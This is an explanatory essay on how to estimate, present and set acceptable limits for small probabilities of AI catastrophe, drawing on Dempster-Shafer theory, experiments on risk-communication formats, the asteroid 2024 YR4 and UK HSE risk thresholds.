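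Another commenter raised a problem for both sides. The risk from an asteroid has a natural baseline, the risk if nobody tried to deflect it. AI has no such baseline. Companies make their products controllable partly to sell them, so it's unclear what "no safety work" would mean. A government also can't learn from an overall probability how much a policy would change the risk, which is what it needs to know.

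### Belief and plausibility

A probability also doesn't show how much the person giving it knows. The CSET brief *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) suggests supplementing it with two quantities from Dempster-Shafer theory, belief and plausibility. Belief measures the evidence for an outcome, and plausibility is one minus the evidence against it.

If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces. The plausibility of a star is 4/6, because up to four faces could have stars. If you assume that the hidden faces have stars in the same proportion as the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

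Lohn writes an expert's position as three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). For a star on the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Then

belief = C, plausibility = C + I, and probability = C / (C + N).

He applies this to the 2023 project's skeptics and concerned participants, whose starting estimates were 250-fold apart. The two groups could have had exactly the same belief in catastrophe:

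| Group | [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] | 0.05% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] | 0.05% | 99.85% | 25% |

If these triplets were their real positions, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about the case against it and about how much they don't know. But Lohn chose the triplets to show that this is mathematically possible, and nobody asked the participants for theirs. He thinks the groups' beliefs probably did differ, because the concerned participants were persuaded by arguments such as the fact that more intelligent species have driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

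The result also depends heavily on his formula for probability, which leaves out ignorance. The concerned group's 25 percent is therefore calculated from only the 0.2 percent of its triplet that isn't ignorance. Another common convention splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Under that convention, the same triplets would give the skeptics a probability of 25 percent and the concerned group 50 percent, shrinking the gap from 250-fold to twofold.

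### Combining two experts

Lohn then considers two experts who are 15 and 20 percent confident of a catastrophe. To combine their estimates, an analyst has to decide whether the other 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance or confidence that no catastrophe will happen.

Suppose one expert assigns 15 percent to catastrophe and 85 percent to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20 percent and 80 percent. Multiplying their numbers gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so belief in catastrophe becomes 0.03 / 0.71, or about 4.2 percent. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief stays at 3 percent and plausibility rises to 32 percent.

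| What the remainder means | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| No catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| No catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

The two experts' combined belief can range from 3 to 32 percent even though their stated confidence stays the same. Dempster's rule gives 4.2 percent, which is lower than either expert's figure, because it treats the experts as independent sources of evidence that both point away from catastrophe. The formula for adding up independent evidence gives the same answer with a prior of 50 percent, but about 81 percent with a prior of 1 percent.

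Lohn concedes that having several rules with varied and sometimes strange results is an important shortcoming. Both rules also assume that experts are independent, so he suggests a version of logarithmic pooling for those who have read the same articles. He accepts that belief and plausibility still put numbers on something nobody can know, and that experts may judge them less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice with them. He uses them mainly to communicate uncertainty better, not to measure the risk more accurately.

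### Objections to belief functions

Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, consider the theory potentially valuable in engineering when measurements are lacking or the knowledge comes from experts. Its critics say it can produce absurd answers. *Zadeh Example* works through a famous case from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor is 99 percent sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumor a 1 percent chance. Another is 99 percent sure that the patient has a concussion and also gives a tumor a 1 percent chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes a tumor certain, because it is the only diagnosis neither doctor has ruled out.

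This result is partly due to the zero probability each doctor gave the other's favorite diagnosis. If each had moved one percentage point from their own favorite to the other's, the combined probability of a tumor would be about 0.5 percent. Even with the zeros, Yager's rule gives a tumor a belief of only 1 in 10,000 and treats almost everything else as ignorance. The case is still a warning for anyone combining estimates of rare catastrophes, because a small change in the probability of an unlikely option can reverse the conclusion.

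Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on probability and causation, has a deeper objection to belief functions. Lohn quotes him as saying that they offer a rich language for describing evidence. But Pearl (1990), in *Reasoning with Belief Functions*, goes on to say that the available methods for turning that evidence into decisions can't use this richness. He argues that belief is the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which is different from the probability that the claim is true.

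He illustrates the difference with a bet about a sandwich. Mary has made either ham or turkey, and Peter will guess which by tossing a fair coin. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right, so he has a 50 percent chance whichever sandwich she made. But his belief that he will win is zero, since neither result of the toss would prove it. Learning which sandwich she made would raise his belief to 50 percent, whether it is ham or turkey. Someone who made decisions based on belief would therefore pay to find out what is in the sandwich, even though the answer would not change the chance of winning.

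The gap between belief and plausibility can also disappear when it shouldn't. Suppose one of three prisoners is guilty, each with a one-third chance, and a jailer tells the first prisoner that the second is innocent. If nobody knows how the jailer chooses a name when the other two are both innocent, the first prisoner's chance of being guilty could be anywhere from 0 to 50 percent. Dempster's rule ignores this uncertainty and gives a belief and a plausibility of exactly 50 percent.

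Sometimes a person wants to know the belief. Pearl (1999), in a message to other researchers, gave the example of a teacher who hates working on Tuesdays and asks for the chance of being forced to because there is no alternative. A government deciding whether to prepare for an AI catastrophe wants to know instead whether the catastrophe will happen. On Pearl's reading, someone could reasonably put belief near zero and plausibility near 100 percent, because no current evidence proves that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe. But those numbers don't help anyone choose a policy. Strat (1990), in *Decision Analysis Using Belief Functions*, accepts that the theory has no formal procedure for making decisions, so the user has to add an assumption.

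### What does a range mean?

Experts could instead give a range, such as 0.01 to 1 percent. When experts give a range for a physical quantity, they mean that the true value probably lies within it. But a probability of AI catastrophe is a degree of belief, and it's not obvious what a person's true degree of belief would be if it isn't the one they report.

In *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, Pearl sensibly interprets the range as how far the person's estimate could move if they learned more. Suppose you have an ordinary coin and one made in a dishonest gambler's basement. You think the gambler's coin is probably fair, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is weighted to land heads 60 percent of the time, and a 10 percent chance that it is weighted to land heads 40 percent of the time. Both coins have a 50 percent chance of heads on the next toss,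 so a bet on that toss is equally good with either coin. But learning how the gambler made the coin could move your estimate to 40 or 60 percent, while little you could learn about the ordinary coin would move your estimate at all.

A range is therefore informative only if the person says what they might learn. If they might learn anything, including whether the catastrophe happens, every range would run from 0 to 100 percent. The skeptics in the 2023 project had a range in this sense, from about 0.09 to 1 percent, depending on what a safety evaluator found.

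Some philosophers say that a person with poor evidence shouldn't have a single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a person's beliefs to a committee whose members each have their own probability. It illustrates the view's appeal with an urn that holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue." No single set of probabilities makes both choices best, but a dislike of unknown odds explains them.

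Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, objects that giving a range instead of a single probability can lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose one bet pays $15 if an event happens and costs $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. Someone whose range runs from 10 to 80 percent could reject each bet when it is offered, because each loses money on average at some probabilities in that range. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, replies that Elga has not proved his case. Even if Elga is right about perfectly rational people, a range can be an honest report from someone who has no settled number.

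It is also harder to reward forecasters for reporting a range honestly. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, confirm earlier findings that no ordinary scoring rule makes honesty the single best strategy for someone whose belief is a range. They propose telling forecasters how likely the decision-maker is to use each of several methods for turning a range into a choice, then picking one of those methods at random to score the forecast. This still requires an observed outcome, so it doesn't help with forecasts of extinction.

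### How a decision-maker would use each

Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.3 percent, and an expert gives a range of 0.01 to 1 percent. We can't tell from that range whether the measure is worth its cost, because 0.3 percent lies inside it.

| How to read the range | Probability to act on | Adopt the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint on a log scale | 0.1% | No |
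| Average, if every order of magnitude is equally likely | 0.21% | No |
| Average, if every percentage is equally likely | 0.5% | Yes |
| Worst case | 1% | Yes |

A range is most useful when it falls entirely on one side of the threshold for action, because the decision-maker can then decide without a more precise estimate. Otherwise, they need either more information or a rule for choosing. A worst-case rule, which uses the highest probability in the range, is cautious, but it lets the person with the highest estimate determine the decision.

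A full probability distribution removes the ambiguity, because the decision-maker can use its average. But the expert has to choose the distribution's shape, and in the table, changing only the shape changes the decision. Lohn similarly complains that analysts can rarely justify the shape they assume.

An order-of-magnitude band, such as 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, is easier for an expert to give than a single probability, and it doesn't imply that anyone can tell 0.3 percent from 0.4 percent. It works well for sorting risks into those that need attention soon and those that don't. But as with any other range, if the threshold falls inside the band, readers can't tell whether the risk is above or below it. Bands also separate 0.9 percent from 1.1 percent, although the two are nearly the same.

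The remaining option is to give a single probability and separately rate the evidence behind it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite work by Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who distinguish three aspects of confidence: how sound the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of extinction from AI rest on weak evidence and that reasonable people disagree widely about them.

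The rating matters most when the decision can wait. In a medical example that Pearl discusses, a patient has a 10 percent chance of stomach cancer based only on how common it is at the clinic. The doctor asks more questions before ordering an invasive test. If the estimate is still 10 percent afterward, and no further question is likely to change it, the doctor no longer has a reason to wait and may reasonably go ahead with the test.

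For AI catastrophe, this last format seems the best of the four, especially if the expert also says which discoveries would raise or lower the number and by how much. A government could use the probability for decisions it must make now, and the rating to decide what to research and which measures should be easy to reverse. It should not lower the probability because of a poor rating, since when evidence is weak the risk could as easily be larger than estimated as smaller. Lohn's practical advice fits this format. He wants policymakers to keep asking for a probability, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't. Experts can answer both questions in words, without using Dempster's rule.

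## How should a very small risk be presented?

Readers can get quite different impressions of the same probability depending on how it is written. Most of the experiments on this come from medicine, where doctors have to explain rare but serious side effects. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 466 findings from 161 articles published through 2020.

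### Percentages and frequencies

*Violence risk assessment and risk communication* (Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor, 2000) found that clinicians judging how dangerous psychiatric patients were saw a much higher risk in "2 out of 10" than in "20%." *Communicating Violence Risk*, a follow-up to that research, reports that clinicians were also more likely to keep a patient in the hospital if they read that 20 out of 100 patients would be violent than if they read that violence was "20% likely." In one comparison, 41 percent of clinicians refused to discharge the patient after reading the frequency, compared with 21 percent after reading the percentage.

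Slovic and his coauthors attribute this to frightening images. A reader who hears that 20 in 100 patients are violent may picture the 20 attacks, while a 20 percent chance describes one patient who probably won't attack anyone.

Later evidence is mixed. Ancker and colleagues discuss five sound comparisons of percentages with frequencies such as "10 in 100," and none found a difference in how large the risk seemed. But *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2021) did find one. About 1,800 people in the UK imagined having a certain chance of dying if they caught the disease, and rated it on a slider from "very low risk" to "very high risk," scored from 0 to 100.

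| Format | Average rating compared with a percentage, for risks of 1 to 20% |
|---|---|
| x in 100 | About 10 points higher |
| x in 1,000 | About 13 points higher |
| 1 in x | About 30 points higher |

The format had a weaker effect at 0.1 percent, the smallest risk in this experiment. It's unclear whether the pattern continues down to one in a million.

The effect also depends on what else readers are told. In a separate experiment with 700 people, a risk seemed larger as a frequency than as a percentage when participants saw only the number. The difference mostly disappeared when they also read a description of the person at risk. The format therefore probably matters more for a bare number in a headline than for the same number in a full briefing.

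A more practical reason to give a frequency when the risk is small is that people seem to misread "0.01%" more easily than "1 in 10,000 people," perhaps because of the zeros. Freeman and colleagues showed 2,500 people a risk in both formats and asked them to repeat it while they could still see it. The odds of repeating the percentage correctly were about three times higher when the risk was 2 percent than when it was 0.01 percent. The size of the risk made no clear difference to how accurately people repeated the number of deaths per 10,000 people. The researchers recommend relying mainly on percentages but also giving the number out of 10,000, because the two formats push readers' impressions in opposite directions.

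### When "1 in 20" feels larger than "5 in 100"

The 1-in-X format had the largest effect in the table and is also very common. In *Health professionals prefer to communicate risk-related numerical information using "1-in-X" ratios*, Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues found that it was the most common format for medical probabilities on the UK National Health Service website, at 45.7 percent.

Researchers first reported in 2011 that a risk written with a numerator of 1, such as "1 in 20", seems larger than the same risk written with a bigger numerator, such as "5 in 100". *Decisive Evidence on a Smaller-Than-You-Think Phenomenon* (Sirota, Juanchich and colleagues, 2014) reported five replications, three of which had no statistically significant result. Together, the replications and the earlier studies included 1,131 people and showed a clear but moderate effect of 0.42 standard deviations.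 If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who reads "1 in 20" would rate the risk higher than a random person who reads "5 in 100" about 62 percent of the time.

*1-in-X bias* reports five experiments with 975 adults, in which 1-in-X ratios led to larger overestimates of the actual probability. People with low numeracy were no more susceptible to this effect than others.

The format of a probability can also affect decisions about real money. Pighin, Bogani and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 people one pound each. Participants could either give up 5 pence or take a 5 percent chance of losing the whole pound, so the average loss was the same. Fewer people took the gamble when they read "1 in 20" than when they read "5 in 100." The effect remained when avoiding the gamble cost 6 pence, but disappeared at 7 pence. So the format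 changed some people's choices when the options were nearly equal, but not when one was clearly better.

The 1-in-X format makes a given risk seem larger to readers. Nobody has a settled explanation, but one idea is that a single victim is easier to picture than several. The public also gave far lower estimates of AI risk when the XPT's organizers asked for answers in that format. The two findings are compatible, because if "1 in 1,000" feels like a big risk, someone who wants to express a small one will choose a larger X.

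The 1-in-X format has another disadvantage when a briefing compares policies. Suppose one policy leaves a risk of 1 in 250 and another 1 in 400. Most readers need a moment to see that the second is smaller, and longer to work out by how much. With a fixed denominator, the risks are 40 and 25 in 10,000, and the difference is 15 in 10,000. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues found strong evidence that people do such calculations more easily with fixed denominators (*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*).

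### Ignoring the denominator

Readers sometimes focus on the number of cases and neglect the total. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as deadly. Pighin and colleagues describe experiments in which people who could win by drawing a red jelly bean preferred a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to one with 3 in 10.

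This bias is the opposite of the 1-in-X effect, since here the larger numerator seems more likely. Researchers don't yet know when each effect will be stronger. The bias is also less reliable than the famous examples suggest. Ancker and colleagues discuss five other comparisons of denominators, only one of which found a difference in perceived probability. A writer can avoid the problem by using the same denominator throughout a document.

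Pictures can leave out the denominator. There is strong evidence that a risk seems larger in a graphic that shows only the people harmed than in one that also shows everyone else. But showing everyone is impractical for very small risks. At 10,000 figures per page, a picture of a one-in-a-million risk would take up 100 pages.

### Familiar risks and ladders

Experiments give little support for explaining an unfamiliar probability by comparing it with other risks. Ancker and colleagues conclude, with moderate confidence, that mentioning the probability of other events doesn't change how large a health risk seems. In interviews by Freeman and colleagues, five of six people found the risk of accidental injury irrelevant to COVID-19, but seven of eight found seasonal flu a useful comparison. The researchers later tested the flu comparison in a survey, and it did not make the information more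 effective.

People can respond more strongly to a description of who is at risk than to the stated probability. In one experiment, they rated a 0.1 percent chance of death for an 85-year-old man with diabetes and a heart condition as higher than a 20 percent chance for a healthy 30-year-old. The numbers were deliberately implausible, so participants may have had good reason to distrust them. Still, the result suggests that a detailed story about how AI could kill everybody could make a small probability presented with it seem larger. There is also moderate evidence that anecdotes about people who suffered a side effect make the side effect seem more likely.

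Risk ladders let readers compare a risk with several others at once. Designers often use a logarithmic scale when some of the risks are very small. In several experiments, risks seemed larger on a logarithmic ladder than when written as 1 in X. But the ladders also showed other hazards, so it's unclear whether the scale or the comparisons caused the difference.

Freeman and colleagues found that 21 of 29 people they interviewed, including health professionals, were confused by a logarithmic ladder or thought it misrepresented the risks. One objected that a 12 percent risk "has been manipulated to look higher." But in a larger experiment, people who saw a 12 percent risk on a logarithmic ladder gave it an average rating of 40 out of 100, compared with 39 for a linear ladder. Worry, understanding and trust did not differ significantly between the two.

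The experiment also included a risk of 0.1 percent, which would have been more relevant here, but the researchers didn't analyze those results because some participants had seen a faulty graphic. For AI risk, a logarithmic ladder is probably still the only practical way to show 1 percent and one in a million in the same picture. It should come with a sentence explaining that each step is a factor of ten.

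### Do small numbers sound less credible?

A low probability can make readers doubt the person who gives it. For their conference presentation *Low Probability, Low Credibility*, Neto, Lewis and Caviola (2023) asked 389 policymakers to rate two statements from an imagined UN climate report. One gave a 5 percent chance that temperatures would rise by at least 6.3°F, and the other gave a 95 percent chance of a rise of at least 3.8°F. The same forecast could support both statements, but policymakers found the 5 percent statement less credible.

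| Group | Number of people | Loss of credibility, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Policymakers | 389 | 0.28 |
| Judges and lawyers | 308 | 0.26 |
| Doctors (about a medical estimate) | 201 | 0.59 |

The doctors also said they would be less likely to recommend a treatment when an adviser described its benefits with a low probability. Neto and colleagues suggest that people find credibility hard to judge, so they treat the probability in a statement as the probability that the statement is right. "There is a 5 percent chance of X" then sounds probably false.

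If this carries over to AI, a forecaster who says "0.4 percent" may seem unreliable to the officials who most need the forecast. One remedy is to state the chance of no catastrophe instead, which is 99.6 percent. But in the COVID-19 study, people who saw the chance of survival had about half the odds of correctly repeating the number out of 10,000 as people who saw the chance of death, and seemed less worried about risky activities. A government that reads "99.6 percent safe" might ignore the other 0.4 percent.

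A second remedy is to present two low probabilities from the same forecast. In an experiment with 799 people, the loss of credibility shrank when participants saw such a pair, for example a 5 percent chance of at least 6.3°F and a 1 percent chance of at least 10.3°F. Someone forecasting AI risk could likewise give the chance of a catastrophe together with the smaller chance of extinction. However, none of these studies tested a main probability below 2.5 percent, so the loss of credibility may be larger or smaller at much lower probabilities.

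Forecasters might also be tempted to avoid numbers. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) found that forecasters who had called an event improbable kept more credibility if they had used words rather than numbers when the event didn't happen, but less when it did. An AI catastrophe that forecasters call improbable usually won't happen, so they may look better for having been vague.

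### Listing the ways it could happen

A briefing on AI risk may give a separate probability for each route to catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a loss of control. In 13 experiments published in 2023, Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor found that dividing an outcome's probability among its possible causes can make the outcome seem less likely, which they called the unlikelihood effect. In one scenario, people had a 58 percent chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some participants read that one kind of flea caused all the infections, while others read about seven kinds that each infected between 7 and 10 percent of people. The second group rated infection as less likely, although the total probability was the same.

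The original explanation was that each small number makes people think "unlikely." Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the data and found that much of the effect came from a minority of participants who gave very low ratings, while most gave ratings near the total. When the researchers repeated the flea experiment and asked people to explain their answers, they found that some had averaged the seven numbers instead of adding them. Participants who mentioned the total of 58 percent showed no effect.

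Simple aids reduced the effect in the flea scenario from 0.70 standard deviations without help to 0.23 with a pie chart, and to zero after participants had practiced adding up similar percentages. The aids worked less well elsewhere. In a scenario with 21 causes that added up to 96 percent, a pie chart reduced the effect only from 1.39 to 0.87.

All the totals in these scenarios were above 50 percent, so nobody knows whether the effect is as strong when the total is itself tiny. But the mistake would matter. If a briefing lists five routes with a 0.4 percent chance each, and no two can happen together, the total is 2 percent. A reader who averages them will think it is 0.4 percent, a fifth of the correct figure. The writer should state the total first and say that the routes add up to it. (People who estimate each route themselves tend to err the other way, as support theory predicts.)

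### Why "remote" is not enough

Words such as "remote" avoid the problems of numbers but create a worse one, because readers take the same word to mean very different probabilities. Mellers and colleagues cite research on the word "possible," for which the middle half of people's interpretations spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning also changes with the subject. To most people, "a good chance" of being assaulted sounds more likely than "a good chance" of rain.

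In 1961, President Kennedy asked the US military's Joint Chiefs of Staff about a plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. They thought it had about a 30 percent chance of success but wrote that it had "a fair chance." The report's author later said they had expected readers to take this as "not too good." Kennedy apparently took it as something better and approved the invasion, which failed.

Some organizations try to fix the problem by giving each word an official range. These are the lowest terms on four such scales.

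| Scale | Lowest term | Official range |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |
| UK intelligence | Remote chance | 0 to about 5% |
| US intelligence | Remote, or almost no chance | 1 to 5% |
| EU medicine labels | Very rare | Below 0.01% |

The IPCC and UK scales each use one term for both a risk of 1 in 100 and a risk of 1 in a million, although the first is 10,000 times as large. On the UK scale, "remote chance" covers the XPT experts' 3 percent estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the public's 1 in 30 million. The US scale has no term for anything below 1 percent. These scales work reasonably well for elections and troop movements, where few important probabilities are this small.

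The medical scale is much finer at the bottom, with separate terms for 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and for 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. But Ancker and colleagues found strong evidence that people who read its words see a higher risk than people who read the numbers that officially define them. For example, a "common" side effect officially affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients, but the word suggests something more frequent. If an organization must use a word, it should print the number beside it every time, not only in a table at the back.

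### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers have had to report small probabilities that change from day to day. On December 27, 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid between about 40 and 90 meters wide that had a small chance of hitting the Earth on December 22, 2032. NASA's estimate passed 1 percent in late January 2025, peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18, and fell close to zero within a week.

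Astronomers use two scales for such risks. The Torino scale, meant for the public, combines the probability of an impact with its energy and gives a whole number from 0 to 10. The Palermo scale, meant for specialists, compares the risk with the background risk, which is the chance that any asteroid at least as energetic will hit the Earth before the date in question:

Palermo value = log₁₀ (impact probability / (background rate per year × years remaining)).

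The standard formula for the background rate is 0.03 × *E*^(−0.8) per year, where *E* is the energy in megatons of TNT. An impact by 2024 YR4 would have released roughly 8 megatons, which gives a rate of about 0.57 percent a year, or 4.5 percent over the nearly eight years remaining. When the impact probability peaked at 3.1 percent, the Palermo value was therefore log₁₀ (3.1 / 4.5), or about −0.2. The table gives the same calculation for other dates.

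| Date in 2025 | Impact probability | Torino | Palermo (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 27 | Just over 1% | 3 | −0.7 |
| February 18 | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| February 20 | 0.28% | 1 | −1.2 |
| February 24 | 0.004% | 0 | −3.0 |

The probability rose before it fell because astronomers were gradually narrowing down where the asteroid would be in 2032. At first they knew only that it would be somewhere in a very long region of space that included the Earth. If the region was 100 times as long as the Earth is wide and every position was equally likely, the chance of a hit was 1 percent. As new observations shrank the region, the Earth took up a larger share of it. When the region was about 32 times as long as the Earth is wide, the chance was 3.1 percent. Further observations shrank the region until it no longer included the Earth, and the probability fell.

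The Torino scale handled this fairly well. According to its official description of level 3, new observations will most likely move the asteroid to level 0. A reader who knew this had less reason to see the rise from 1 to 3 percent as a trend. But the scale is coarse. For an asteroid of this size, level 3 runs from 1 percent almost to certainty, so the level stayed the same while the probability tripled. The Palermo value did change, and even its peak of −0.2 meant that this asteroid was less of a threat than all the others of its size or larger put together. But few members of the public would know how to interpret that number.

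Someone could build a Palermo scale for AI, using catastrophes that killed a tenth of humanity as the background. These have happened at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year since 1500, which gives 15.6 percent over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The XPT superforecasters' 2.13 percent for an AI catastrophe would then score −0.9, and the experts' 12 percent would score −0.1. But 0.2 percent a year is only about one event in five centuries, so this background rate is far less certain than the one for asteroids. AI forecasters also can't say that a few more weeks of observations will probably settle the question.

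### A worked briefing line

The following example combines these findings for a government choosing between AI policies. The panel and its numbers are invented. The only real rate is the historical one above, which is used for comparison.

> The median estimate of 40 experts is that, if governments adopt no new rules, there is a 0.4 percent chance (40 in 10,000) that AI kills at least 10 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2050. Individual estimates range from 1 to 800 in 10,000. These are judgments, not calculations from past cases. Judging by history since 1500, the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause before 2050 is about 500 in 10,000. The experts' median estimate for AI is 30 in 10,000 with mandatory safety testing, and 20 in 10,000 if there is also a limit on the largest training runs.

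Some parts of this have much better experimental support than others.

| Element | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Event, worded as the chance that it happens | Moderate. Wording it as the chance of safety makes the risk seem smaller and the number harder to repeat. |
| Horizon | Little. It mainly prevents ambiguity. |
| Conditions | None. They are needed to define the number. |
| Percentage and frequency together | Partial. The formats give different impressions, but Freeman and colleagues didn't test the pair against a percentage alone. |
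| One fixed denominator | Strong. It avoids the 1-in-X effect and makes differences easier to calculate. |
| Range across experts | Mixed. In some experiments, showing uncertainty made a risk seem larger, and in others it made no difference. |
| One comparison | Weak. Comparisons rarely change how large a risk seems. |
| Basis of the estimate | Preference only. People in the UK ranked it among the most useful additions to a risk score. |
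| Number under each policy | Partial. People in the UK also wanted to know how to reduce the risk, and the fixed denominator helps them compare options. |

The line stating the risk should include the time horizon and conditions, even without experiments to support including them. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient materials, recommends stating the time period and the group a number refers to, for example that 10 in 100 people with a condition develop diabetes every year. A catastrophe has no such group, so the briefing should say once that "40 in 10,000" means 40 out of 10,000 imagined futures. Otherwise readers might think 40 in every 10,000 people will die.

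Most of this evidence comes from people reading about their own health, not officials reading about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilizing the public. But it compared themes, such as jobs and children, and did not test different ways of writing a probability.

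The denominator should be large enough to make the smallest figure in the briefing a whole number. Here the lowest expert estimate is 1 in 10,000, so a denominator of 10,000 works. If that estimate had been one in a million, it would have to be written as "0.01 in 10,000," which is hard to picture. It would then be better to write every figure out of a million, making the median 4,000 and the experts' range 1 to 80,000.

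## When is a small risk large enough to act on?

A government with a clear estimate of a risk still has to decide whether the risk is too high. Regulators of factories, railways and power plants routinely make such decisions, and some have published their limits. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, explains its limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

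The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death to members of the public above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable whatever the benefits, with rare exceptions. It considers a risk below 1 in a million a year "broadly acceptable" and seldom asks for further action. For comparison, a person's risk of dying from any cause averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

Between those limits, HSE tolerates a risk if the activity behind it brings benefits and the company has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The company can stop adding precautions once the next one would cost far more than it is worth. To make this comparison, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million in 2001, and used a higher value for risks that people especially dread.

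The size of a risk doesn't always determine whether to act on it. In the late 1990s, gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below the lower limit. HSE still enforced the rules firmly, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks.

HSE has a separate limit for accidents that kill many people at once. At a single industrial site, the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people should be less than 1 in 5,000 per year. This limit comes from a political decision about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk from a group of industrial installations to be just tolerable.

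Engineers set limits for different death tolls by drawing an FN-curve, which shows how often accidents may kill at least N people. The simplest curve requires the probability to fall tenfold when deaths rise tenfold. Some regulators are stricter. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where the limit falls a hundredfold, from 1 in 100,000 a year for 10 deaths to 1 in 10 million a year for 100 deaths.

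### Extending the limits to 800 million deaths

Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill 10 percent of humanity, and everyone is equally likely to die. Your risk of dying in it is then a tenth of its probability, so HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 would allow a catastrophe with a 1 in 1,000 chance per year. The limits for groups lead to very different results.

| Limit | Highest yearly probability allowed |
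|---|---|
| HSE, unacceptable risk to one person | 1 in 1,000 |
| HSE, broadly acceptable risk to one person | 1 in 100,000 |
| HSE's 50-death limit, falling in proportion to deaths | 1 in 80 billion |
| Dutch nuclear limit | 1 in 640 quintillion |

The XPT superforecasters' 2.13 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 averages about 1 in 3,600 a year, and the experts' 12 percent averages about 1 in 610. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' figure would put each person's annual risk in HSE's middle band, and the experts' figure would put it over the upper limit. Some catastrophes would kill far more than a tenth, so the risk to each person is higher than this. If the catastrophes short of extinction killed 30 percent of people on average, the superforecasters' estimates would exceed the limit too.

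The limits for groups are much harder to extend this far. HSE's limit for 50-death accidents at one industrial site allows an average of one death per century. Applying the same average to catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity gives a limit of 1 in 80 billion per year. This limit is not adjusted for AI's worldwide use or its correspondingly larger benefits. Catastrophes of that size have also happened at a rate of about 0.2 percent a year since 1500, which is 160 million times the limit. Nobody could show that AI meets the limit, since the chance of a flaw in the safety argument would be far larger than 1 in 80 billion.

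HSE warns that its limit for groups directly applies only to major industrial installations, and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium. Regulators also disagree about accidents that would kill far fewer than a million people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year.

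The limit for individuals needs no such extrapolation, but it doesn't distinguish 800 million separate deaths from 800 million at once, which could bring down the institutions that survivors depend on. HSE accepts that society may refuse some risks because the consequences are "too extreme, however small the likelihood." Its limit for individuals is therefore best read as a minimum standard, which the risk from AI already fails if the experts are right.

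### Should AI have a numerical limit?

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should develop limits for AI that set a maximum probability for a given amount of harm. If a government sets the limit in advance, a company can't look at its estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. A common unit such as expected deaths would also help companies divide their effort between preventing cyberattacks and preventing biological weapons in proportion to the danger of each. Companies would still be free to choose how to comply.

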